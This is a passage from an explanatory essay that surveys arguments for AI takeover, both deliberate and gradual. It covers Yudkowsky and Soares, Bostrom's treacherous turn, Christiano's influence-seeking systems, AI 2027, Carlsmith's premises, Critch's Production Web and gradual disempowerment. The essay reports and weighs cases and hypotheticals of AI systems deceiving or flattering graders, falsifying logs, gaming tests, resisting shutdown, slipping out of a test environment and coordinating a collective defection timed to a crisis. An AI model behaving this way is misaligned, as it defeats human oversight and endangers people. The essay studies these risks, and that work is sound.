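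But a reason to want power may be weak. Most people have a reason to want more money, but few rob banks to get it. The sand counter's reasons would lead to a takeover only if it pursued its goal very persistently and had no other aim that held it back.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, argues that a capable AI will also be persistent. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that an AI can complete long tasks in an unpredictable world only if it keeps finding ways around obstacles without dropping the task. The chess program Stockfish already does this within chess, changing its plans whenever an opponent interferes with them but always playing to win. A system that worked this way in the real world would treat a person's attempt to turn it off as another obstacle.

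Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, gives a small example of such persistence. OpenAI was testing whether its o1-preview model could break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text, but the software failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control interface on the machine running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the software with an instruction to print the text. The episode shows a model getting around a barrier in a way its developers hadn't planned, and Yudkowsky expects more of this as companies train models on harder problems. It is not evidence that the model wanted power, because it was still doing the task it had been set.

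Yudkowsky doubts that building a less determined AI would help for long. If OpenAI's AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, a competitor would continue. This prediction is as much about companies as about AI, and it would be wrong if governments agreed to stop the companies, as Yudkowsky wants.

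### Why the goal would be the wrong one

Yudkowsky and Soares make their fullest case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Kraus's review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), summarises their explanation of why an AI's goals would go wrong. Engineers run a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until a modern AI performs well, rather than writing its goals into it, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will do in a new situation.

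Their main analogy is with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate well and had children. It gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until supermarkets made both abundant. Likewise, an AI trained to be helpful might acquire a goal that merely coincided with being helpful during training. MIRI therefore worries less that developers will choose a bad goal than that they can't instil any particular goal.

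Kraus replies that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and make corrections. This difference should make AI training easier to steer. MIRI answers that the tests can't cover the most important case, in which the AI is able to take over. Watching a politician play a board game wouldn't show whether they would abuse great power. In the same way, an AI that can't take over may behave well for reasons that disappear once it can.

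The board-game comparison is persuasive if the AI already has a hidden aim and knows that people are watching. If it has no such aim, good behaviour in tests is much better evidence. Kraus also asks why there should be a sharp divide between systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to take control. If abilities grow in small steps, each generation might resemble the last closely enough for the same safety methods to keep working. Even then, some system would be the first that could take control, and its developers would have to rely on what they had learned from systems that couldn't.

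### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how the reassuring evidence might build up. In his scenario, driverless vehicles crash and military drones kill civilians. Engineers make the systems smarter and accidents become less common, so everybody concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general system in isolation, find it cooperative, and release it. Once it is strong enough, the system stops cooperating and pursues its own goal, which Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*.

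An AI that seizes control on purpose need not have planned to from the start. Suppose its goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first the only way to do this is to be useful and pleasant, and the AI gets better at both. Eventually it is clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Until then, it has no hidden plans for a search to find. An AI might also sacrifice itself. It could malfunction on purpose to teach its engineers a false lesson, so that they trust a successor with a similar goal.

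In the quick version, the turn comes when the AI has a decisive strategic advantage. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, break this account into six conditions:

- An AI that improves itself could become superintelligent.
- Somebody builds such an AI.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't adopt safe goals of its own accord.
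- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

This kind of catastrophe requires all six conditions, so preventing any one of them would avert it. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response above 90%, so they evidently think none of the six is likely to fail unless governments intervene.

Their confidence that containment would fail depends on how quickly a superintelligence could develop weapons. As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people. They would do almost two centuries of thinking every week, but MIRI concedes that they would still have to wait for experiments. Suppose a weapon would take human scientists ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one waiting for results. At 10,000 times the speed, the thinking would take about eight hours, but the scientists would still have to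 wait a year for results.

MIRI also expects an AI to spend less time waiting for experiments. People who design space probes simulate a great deal and test little because each test is expensive, and a very fast thinker would do the same because each experiment would be slow compared with its thinking. It could also work with engineered microbes or tiny machines, which act and multiply quickly. One tonne of machinery that copied itself every three days would exceed a trillion tonnes after 40 doublings, or four months. Kraus doubts that inventing such machinery would be easy, especially for an AI only moderately beyond human ability. The argument for a very rapid victory is weakest on experiments, since nobody knows how much of that work an AI could avoid.

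Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their argument with a story about an AI called Sable. It secretly copies itself out of its developer's control, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Kraus objects that the people in the story are implausibly careless. Sable's developer does no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects an AI during a years-long plague.

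When the story begins, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Kraus finds it especially hard to believe that people would still be so careless with AI that capable. The story is wrong about testing at least, since OpenAI was checking its models for dangerous hacking skills as early as 2024. But testing would help only if it detected a system like Sable and the developer acted on the results.

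### Killing people without hating them

MIRI describes several ways in which an AI might kill everyone without any ill will. It could use the air, water, food and sunlight that people need, or the atoms in their bodies, for something else. It might kill people to prevent them from building a rival superintelligence with different goals. Or its factories might give off so much heat and waste that the Earth became uninhabitable within months.

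Under Ward and colleagues' test, people's deaths would be a means only if the AI killed them as potential competitors. Even if it dismantled people for their atoms, their deaths would count as a side effect, because the AI would want the atoms just as much if everyone were already dead.

An AI would give up very little by leaving people alive. Yudkowsky calculates that Earth takes up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that share of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but has no reason to give.

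Redwood Research's more hopeful estimate uses the same kind of arithmetic but allows for an AI that cares about people faintly, so the disagreement is about whether AI would care at all. The online *Resources for Chapter 5* of Yudkowsky and Soares's book state that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. Yudkowsky adds that there are far more possible uses for $77 than Arnault could ever fund, so any given one will probably get nothing. But human survival isn't a random choice among those uses, because developers train AI on human writing and reward it for pleasing human users. Some trace of concern for people therefore seems likelier than concern for, say, beetles. It might not be the kind of concern people would want, however, as in the example of the AI that cared, in a way, about its happy sponsor.

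### How training could select systems that want influence

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) begins by rejecting the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. Its first part describes people gradually losing control to systems that pursue crude measures of success. Its second part describes AI systems that seek control on purpose but are patient about taking it.

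Training tests many possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Suppose one candidate system's goal is to do its job. Another's goal is to gain influence, and it understands the world well enough to realise that it will succeed only if it pleases its developers. Both do the job well and get the same score, so training does not select for the first over the second.

Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Influence is useful for many goals, and the goal the developers intended is a narrow target, so influence-seekers could be common. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn roughly the right goal while it is still too simple to benefit from scheming. But if it still understood the goal imperfectly when it became sophisticated, a slightly stronger tendency to seek influence could raise its score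 as much as a better understanding of the goal. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

Graders' mistakes would make things worse. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* points out that confused or misinformed graders will sometimes mark down an AI that told them the truth and reward one that fooled them. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), a talk to AI researchers, describes this kind of cheating in stages. An AI might flatter its graders, write code that fools their tests, falsify the logs they check later, or take over the server where they would look for errors. In the most extreme stage, all the AI systems together could disempower humanity, after which nobody could ever lower their scores.

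Christiano doesn't expect a steady progression from one stage to the next, because people would catch most of the early cheating and train against it. An AI could learn from this not to cheat at all, or it could learn to avoid only the cheating that people detect. Both outcomes are consistent with the same corrections, and he thinks it is unclear which one training would produce.

Influence-seeking would be hard to remove once it was established. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Monitoring works only while the monitor understands more than the system it watches. Once AI systems understand more than people do, the monitors have to be AI systems, and training may have made them influence-seekers as well.

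So for years the systems would run profitable services and give good advice, since this would bring them more customers and responsibility. Some would misjudge their chances. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law-enforcement system might seize resources to prevent its own shutdown. People would probably understand the general danger but find it hard to judge its size, and a real solution might be expensive. If they dealt with every small failure efficiently, they might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into paying for a solution.

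### Why the systems would defect together

A single rebellious AI would fail in this scenario, because other AI systems would report or fight it. A takeover could succeed only if many of them rebelled at about the same time. Christiano compares this to a coup, in which each officer wants to join only if enough others will.

AI systems with the same goals could all obey or all rebel, depending on what each expects the others to do. Suppose 1,000 systems run the important parts of the economy, and a takeover needs 600 of them. Each system values obedience at 1, a share in a successful takeover at 10, and a failed rebellion at 0, so it should join if it thinks the chance of success is above 10%. If each expects the others to stay loyal, it sees almost no chance of success and obeys, but if each expects the others to rebel, they all rebel.

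If a war breaks out, human operators are busy, communications fail and strange behaviour is easier to hide, so a takeover might need only 100 systems. When a few misbehave early, success looks more likely to the rest, and more join. This is why *What failure looks like* predicts that the break will come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Some systems fail, the disruption pushes others into conditions they were never trained for, and people make it worse by panicking. To those living through it, this might look like any other collapse of a complicated system, but the influence-seeking systems are still there afterwards and people can't get rid of them.

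For AI systems to seize control together, they must share the same flaw and have goals they can all achieve at once. A shared flaw is plausible if companies train the systems in similar ways. Christiano's examples include systems that would be satisfied with controlling their own reward signals, and a thousand of these could all succeed without conflict. Systems that each sought all the world's resources would have much more reason to betray one another, and some might do better by siding with people.

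Christiano put the chance of outcomes like these at "tens of percent" but did not consider them very likely. He also said that if the underlying problems are real, experiments will probably show them clearly in advance.

### Where the two versions differ

| | Quick version | Patient version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | One that pulls far ahead | Many, already running much of the economy |
| Warning shots | Few, and easily misread as ordinary faults | Small failures early on, fewer once systems learn what people punish |
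| Trigger | The AI becomes strong enough to win | A shock makes it hard for people to recover |
| Point of no return | When one AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps unnoticed | When people could not recover if many systems failed at once |

A quick takeover would depend on the AI's strength, but a slow one would depend as much on people's reliance on AI, so the systems involved could each be much weaker. A country whose hospitals, power grid and army could run without AI would be safer from a slow takeover, but perhaps no safer from a quick one.

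The point of no return is easier to miss in the patient version than it appears from the table. Dependence builds up slowly, and the only way to test whether people could still recover would be to switch off a great many systems. A government might pass the point in peacetime without knowing it, or might not pass it until the first day of a war.

Warning shots also carry a risk. Christiano imagines AI systems taking over North Korea, which he thinks is unlikely. This would be a very clear warning, but if developers simply added it to their training data as an example of what not to do, later systems might learn that a takeover has to be bigger to succeed.

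The two versions differ less if AI improves very quickly. *What failure looks like* assumes that companies have time to deploy AI widely. If AI improved fast enough, they wouldn't, and Christiano says his expectations would then be closer to the stereotype. He thinks the basic problem would be the same but would unfold inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. The laboratory would rely on AI to do research, write code and monitor other AI. It would have the same difficulty telling honest systems from those that only seemed honest, with far fewer people to notice and much less time.

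### *AI 2027* as an example

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeover that begins in this way. Its dates are forecasts made when it was published on 3 April 2025. Scott Alexander, one of its writers, gives the timetable in his summary, *Introducing AI 2027*. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American system, and the resulting arms race leads both countries to cut corners on safety. By about 2029, AI has automated most of the economy.

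The scenario has two endings. In one, the United States uses its superintelligence to build robots quickly, unaware that the AI is deceiving it. Once there are enough robots, the AI releases a biological weapon that kills everyone, and it continues to expand. In the other, the leading company, OpenBrain, discovers that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned. The company shuts the model down and switches to designs whose reasoning people can monitor.

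The first ending is quick, but the superintelligence still has to wait until robots can replace human workers. If it had killed everyone in early 2028, nobody would have been left to repair its power stations. Until the robots are ready, people could in principle still stop it. The point of no return therefore comes some time before the attack, when the AI no longer needs human workers and the government still trusts it.

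In early 2026 the AI Futures Project revised two of its assumptions. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong rivals, each only a month behind, and considers whether Agent-4 would resist being shut down. The first change brings the scenario closer to Christiano's, because several powerful systems would have to decide whether to oppose one another or cooperate.

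### Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith sets out an argument for intentional takeover that doesn't require a sudden jump in AI ability or a single AI that dominates the world. He discusses the common comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species, and finds it suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI they build.

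His own argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such AI | 80% | 52% |
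| Making it safe from unintended power-seeking is much harder than making a version that is unsafe but looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

This estimate dates from April 2021, and Carlsmith called it highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10%. Faster AI progress alone can't explain the increase. Even if the first two premises were certain, his original figures for the other four would put the total just under 10%, so he must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of those four.

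Carlsmith separates the fourth and fifth premises because he thinks people may respond to serious damage and stop it from spreading. In the quick version they have almost no chance to respond, because the first serious takeover attempt succeeds. Someone who finds that version convincing should give the fifth premise a probability well above 40%. In the patient version, the probability depends more on whether people learn the right lesson from the trillion dollars of damage.

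### Conflicting goals without violence

A sceptic could accept that an AI would want different things from people and still doubt that it would attack them. Countries with incompatible aims routinely trade with each other. War is risky and destructive, and an AI that could get most of what it wanted through trade would have little reason to start one.

A weak AI has good reason to cooperate with people, and proponents of intended takeover agree. The Alignment Forum's page *Treacherous Turn* describes an agent that prefers trade and cooperation until it can get more by force. An AI that keeps a promise only because it fears punishment may break it once the threat is gone. Suppose an AI values its current arrangement with people at 30% of what complete control would be worth to it, and a failed rebellion at nothing. It does better by cooperating while its chance of winning is below 30%, and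 by rebelling once its chance is higher.

Some people reply that trade would remain worthwhile however strong the AI became. They appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a country better at producing everything gains from trading with a worse one. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Both want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all 60 buns, swaps 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, and makes its other 15 hot dogs itself, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

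So trade saves Freedonia an hour. But this calculation assumes Sylvania will continue to exist, and it leaves out what Freedonia could do with Sylvania's land. If Freedonia could put its own bakeries there and save two hours, it would gain more from conquest than from trade. Even after the car arrived, horses had a comparative advantage in some kind of work, but that work often didn't earn enough to pay for their hay.

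This rebuts the claim that trade is always enough, but it doesn't show that an AI would always gain from conquest. An AI might still lose more than it gained from war if people, or AI systems on their side, could do a great deal of damage. Kraus suggests that there could be billions of capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, and that they wouldn't need to be perfectly aligned to prevent widespread collusion. This protection would be weaker if the AI systems could reach a settlement among themselves that left people out.

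An AI and humans could also strike a lasting bargain. Bostrom notes that an agent might rewrite its own goals so that it valued keeping its promises as an end in itself, and let others check the change. An AI could do this while still weak, in return for resources or a guarantee against deletion. People would need to read its goals to know that the bargain was real, and MIRI argues that nobody can do this reliably.

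A seizure of power need not be violent. *What failure looks like* includes a version in which leaders still hold office and the government still works, but AI runs the ministries, the police and the army. One day a general gives an order and nothing happens. The general's alarmed superiors order a response, but that order has to go through the same AI systems.

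## The view that people will lose control gradually without any AI intending it

People could also lose control of the world without any AI trying to take it. On this view, companies, governments and individuals keep handing work to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. None of them wants humanity to lose its influence, but after enough of these decisions people can no longer change course.

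### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano describes one version in the first part of *What failure looks like*, which starts from a limit on trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. Trial and error doesn't help someone who wants Bob to work out whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether he got the answer right. To help him, that person would have to understand the question themselves.

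Because AI training works by trial and error, Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between how well people can achieve goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. AI would become much better at raising people's reported satisfaction than at helping them live well, and better at making them rich on paper than at giving them control over resources.

People would still want to use such powerful tools, so they would give them proxy goals. Suppose a police force can prevent a burglary for $5,000 or discourage a victim from reporting one for $500. With $50,000, it can cut reported burglaries by 10 honestly or by 100 dishonestly, and an AI that tries everything will find the cheaper method. Similarly, companies would increasingly make their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. If investors tried to do good with the money, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking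 they had succeeded.

For a while, people would notice problems and respond. For example, the police could survey households about crime instead of counting reports. But as society grew more complicated, good corrections would become too hard for people to find, so they would use AI to find them too and judge its work by yet another measure. Eventually, millions of systems with simple goals would work against any large correction.

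Christiano thinks people may never all agree that things have gone wrong. Many would vaguely sense a problem and support populist reforms, but the reforms would mostly fail to address it. A country that stopped using AI systems would fall behind economically and militarily. Intellectuals would disagree about whether anything was wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while and the systems' behaviour would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some would reasonably argue that the systems' purposes were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

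Commenting on *What failure looks like*, Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make this worse, since organisations already chase what is easy to measure and a generally intelligent AI should be able to pursue other goals too. Christiano agreed that AI doesn't have to be better at pursuing easily measured goals than other goals. He was predicting what would happen with training methods that repeat whatever works, so a better method would weaken the argument.

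### The Production Web

Critch puts more weight on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, from 2021, he imagines technology companies selling a program that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their job. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so firms in nearly every industry adopt it.

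In one scenario, the most automated firms close deals fastest, so they begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a network that Critch calls the Production Web. Together they cover materials, property, construction and utilities, and with robotic factories they can make almost anything without outside help. Within a few years they replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous payoffs.

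Goods are cheap and plentiful, so courts that look for harm to consumers find none. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are bad for humanity, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down their well-defended facilities. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

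Critch tells the story in several ways to show how little the details matter. AI might replace either managers or engineers first. Banks might automate to keep up with the companies. Governments might demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules would then attract them and boom, and stricter countries would relax their rules or lose importance.

He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't much matter who walks in front. Persuading one person to eat elsewhere can be harder than changing the whole group's plan. Competition among companies to increase production works similarly. If one company keeps its human managers, its customers move to a company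 that has automated management, so its refusal affects which companies automate but not whether automation happens.

Fixing or shutting down one AI system may therefore achieve little, because another will take its place. Critch wants AI developers to give their systems strong preferences against harming humanity, but he also wants people to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

Competition alone doesn't explain why everyone dies in Critch's story, though. A company whose AI really served its shareholders could automate fully and trade just as fast without using up the oxygen they breathe. Critch's companies use it up partly because their real goals are opaque sets of numbers left over from training the software to be productive. If people could give the companies better goals, the outcome would depend on how much business a company lost by sparing the things people need.

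### The Flash Economy

Critch thinks the same process could run much faster. In his Flash Economy scenario, a company promotes its new digital currency by giving away software that negotiates deals. Developers use it to set up automated organisations, which find business opportunities, arrange deals by email and take a cut. Dozens of these organisations exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites and leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with them.

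In the second half of the year, one organisation starts building free solar-powered homes, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of month 12. Homeowners who might object to falling house prices receive free cars and yachts. Early in the second year, an organisation persuades every nuclear power to disarm, partly by sending armed drones to some of the leaders.

Three organisations then begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials.

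As in the slower story, the machines use up the land and water, and people die as a side effect. The armed drones are a further sign that the takeover itself is intended. The speed also changes who could object in time. Only well-connected executives and intelligence agencies notice how much of the economy the organisations influence before those organisations have their own defended facilities.

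### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of the gradual view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well at present, though far from perfectly, and that this depends on people's influence over them. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions need them to work, pay taxes, fight and obey.

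Rulers and institutions depend on people's work, which gives people influence over them. A king who starves his peasants, for example, soon has no harvest and no army, whether or not they revolt. This influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. If AI does the work instead, institutions can drift away from what people want without collapsing. AI may also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do.

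Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people have less and less say, though they may stay comfortable or even grow richer. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

### The economy

Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. So the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as arithmetic, but people still had to decide what to calculate. AI could take over those decisions too. Workers would then lose their wages and, unless somebody redistributed the profits, their spending power.

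Competition pushes companies to replace workers with AI, and so does the ease of copying AI, since a human expert takes years to train. The law adds to the pressure because employers owe people minimum wages and safe conditions but owe almost nothing to software. Even the expectation of automation can speed it up. A student who expects AI to read medical scans within ten years has a reason not to become a radiologist, and the resulting shortage gives hospitals a reason to buy the AI.

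Wages might be a poor warning sign that people are losing control. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls steadily to zero. In this model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so people in the early years would see high pay and a booming economy.

People who own shares would still have an income, but owning a lot at the start doesn't guarantee influence in an economy that is changing quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

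### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art a little like living things that spread from person to person. Some spread because they help people, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, all of them have needed human hosts. This has limited the damage, because a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them.

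AI systems can now write stories, hold conversations and select what people see. If they also become a large part of culture's audience, ideas could spread because they suit AI rather than people. An ideology hostile to humans could survive without human followers. AI could also produce and test new ideas far faster, leaving people less time to build up resistance to them, as they slowly did with spam.

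An early example of a pattern spreading through AI is Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour, which shows that people can still suppress a pattern they dislike.

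Culture could flourish while losing influence. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and a wider audience than their ancestors did, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position.

### The state

Governments have had practical reasons to look after their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on people for money, labour and soldiers. An educated workforce makes a country richer, and citizens with political rights may fight harder for it. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who will refuse to carry out orders that are bad enough.

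AI could remove the reasons governments have to serve their citizens. It could earn the money that governments tax, staff the police and the army, and predict protests early enough to prevent them. It could also draft and interpret laws that no citizen, and perhaps no politician, fully understands. Rivalry between countries would make these uses of AI hard to refuse, since a government that relied on people might fall behind one that relied on AI.

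The nearest existing example is the *rentier state*, a government funded largely by income from resources such as oil. It has less need to tax its citizens, who in turn take less part in politics, and it can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. The comparison isn't conclusive, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so a state run by AI could depend on its citizens even less.

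For example, a hypothetical country taxes wages and profits at 30%, and wages start at 60% of national income. AI then triples the economy while total wages fall by half.

| Billions of dollars a year | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 300 |
| Profits | 400 | 2,700 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 90 |
| Tax from profits | 120 | 810 |
| Extra tax if wages rise by 1% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Extra tax if profits rise by 1% | 1.2 | 8.1 |

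Suppose the government has $1.5 billion to spend each year. It can improve schools, which raises wages by 1%, or supply more electricity to data centres, which raises profits by 1%. The only option that pays for itself is schools before AI and electricity afterwards.

Workers also lose the power to disrupt the economy by striking. Before AI, a month-long general strike could stop most of the economy and cost the government up to $25 billion in tax. After AI is adopted, it keeps working during a strike, and the government loses at most $7.5 billion of the $75 billion it collects each month. No one in this example has decided to ignore the workers, and they can still vote, but the government has much less to lose by disappointing them.

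### How one loss speeds up another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not keep each other in check, because influence can flow between them whether or not it helps people. Voters might use the state to restrain the economy, but an industry can also use its money to shape laws and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

AI companies in the invented country would have a lot of that kind of influence. If companies earning a tenth of the profits threatened to leave, the government would risk losing $81 billion, nearly as much as it collects from all the country's workers. That would give it a strong reason to relax the rules on replacing people, which would raise profits and reduce wages further.

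Using one institution to repair another can also move the problem elsewhere. The government could pay workers $300 billion a year to make up for their lost wages and still have $600 billion left, twice its former budget. Workers would have more money after tax than before AI, but more than half of it would come from the government. This would give the state economic power over citizens, who used to have some over the state.

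The same thing could happen with culture. If a government protected people from manipulative AI by regulating what AI systems could publish, it would gain power over what people read. Giving voters more direct control could help restrain the government, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to the people or AI systems that shape voters' opinions.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major decisions AI makes, restricting the assets it can own, taxing its revenues and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more valuable an activity is, the harder companies will try to get around a limit on it. A country could also fall behind if it were the only one to adopt strict limits. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

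The argument for this view assumes that AI keeps improving while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds this assumption throughout the literature on gradual scenarios.

### From lost influence to extinction

Powerless people could still live well, so the argument needs a further step, about scarce resources, to reach extinction. AI might make most goods cheap while driving up the price of land, energy and raw materials.

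Suppose a field earns its owner $1,000 a year growing wheat, and an AI company offers $5,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. If most owners accept such offers, wheat becomes scarce, and farmers will grow it only if it sells for about five times the old price. People with shares in AI companies could afford that, but people who had lost their wages might not. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a world where entertainment is abundant, with cheap virtual worlds and drugs that produce pleasant moods, while some necessities are unaffordable.

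In the past, a society that stopped feeding its people would eventually collapse because it needed them, but an economy run by AI could continue without them. The loss of human influence would also be worldwide and permanent, so no unaffected country could help. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think this loss could plausibly end in human extinction.

This is the least secure step in the argument. For everyone to starve, private wealth, charity and public welfare would all have to fail, everywhere and permanently. Redwood Research's point about how few resources it would take to keep people alive also applies, though less strongly while the economy is confined to Earth, where people need a much larger share of the land and energy. But permanent disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

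### Whether the AI really lacks intent

Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, objected in the comments on *What failure looks like* that Christiano's wording was misleading, because readers might think the story ended without robot armies seizing the world. Shulman argued that by then any effective army would be made up of robots controlled by AI systems with bad goals. He pointed to a Vox article that had presented the first part as a story of human irrelevance rather than extinction.

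Christiano agreed that he had not made the end state clear, and called the first part "misleading" about time. That part describes the last period in which people could still have prevented the disaster, which might seem brief to an onlooker. He expected a robot takeover to follow, perhaps about a year later. He remarked that if machines had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors by 2050, it wasn't clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. So even this "gradual" catastrophe could be over within a few years.

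He had ended the story early because he thought the important mistakes came before the violence. In his view, people can probably build AI that avoids killing anyone, for example by training it to take actions that would look acceptable on video. But the videos would still look fine after people had lost control, because the problem would be too complicated for people to see.

Shulman answered that Christiano had described how such an AI could tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that most ways of tampering would leave early signs that a weaker AI could recognise, so this safeguard would probably not fail until quite late.

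Shulman also doubted that a half-controlled world could last. If people still had fairly trustworthy AI, they would immediately use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage. If they could no longer do that, they would go on to lose nearly everything. This is a good objection to a decline that lasts for generations, but a weaker one to the brief period Christiano had in mind.

The AI systems in the first part pursue simple goals, and their combined efforts oppose large-scale repairs. Some readers had also mistakenly pictured them as a collection of narrow tools without goals. An AI that resists repair because repair would lower its score is seeking power as a means, even if its only goal is to keep reported crime low.

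Whether the AI has to resist matters because the first part doesn't describe extinction. As Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, points out, it is an existential catastrophe only if the situation becomes permanent. Clarke gives five reasons why it might:

- Anyone who gives up the AI falls behind those who keep it.
- People who profit from the AI block attempts to regulate it.
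- People honestly disagree about whether the situation is bad.
- Society comes to depend on the AI and can't function without it.
- The AI systems themselves resist correction.

Clarke compares this with the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns to keep up with the others, and trade with the British made people better off at first. The British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. The comparison shows how people can lose control through a series of sensible trades, but it also supports Shulman's side, because the final stage was deliberate.

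Only the last of the five reasons requires the AI to resist. The others explain why people would keep using AI, but they don't fully explain why people couldn't improve it. For example, YouTube originally optimized its recommendation system for clicks, and later changed the system without giving up recommendations. In a later clarification, quoted in a comment on *What failure looks like*, Christiano says misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem becomes permanent.

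Gradual disempowerment offers another explanation of how a catastrophe could become permanent. The AI might accept every correction, but ordinary people would no longer have the economic or political power to insist on one. If this explanation is wrong, the gradual view depends much more on power-seeking AI than it first appears to.

### Which outcomes nobody intends

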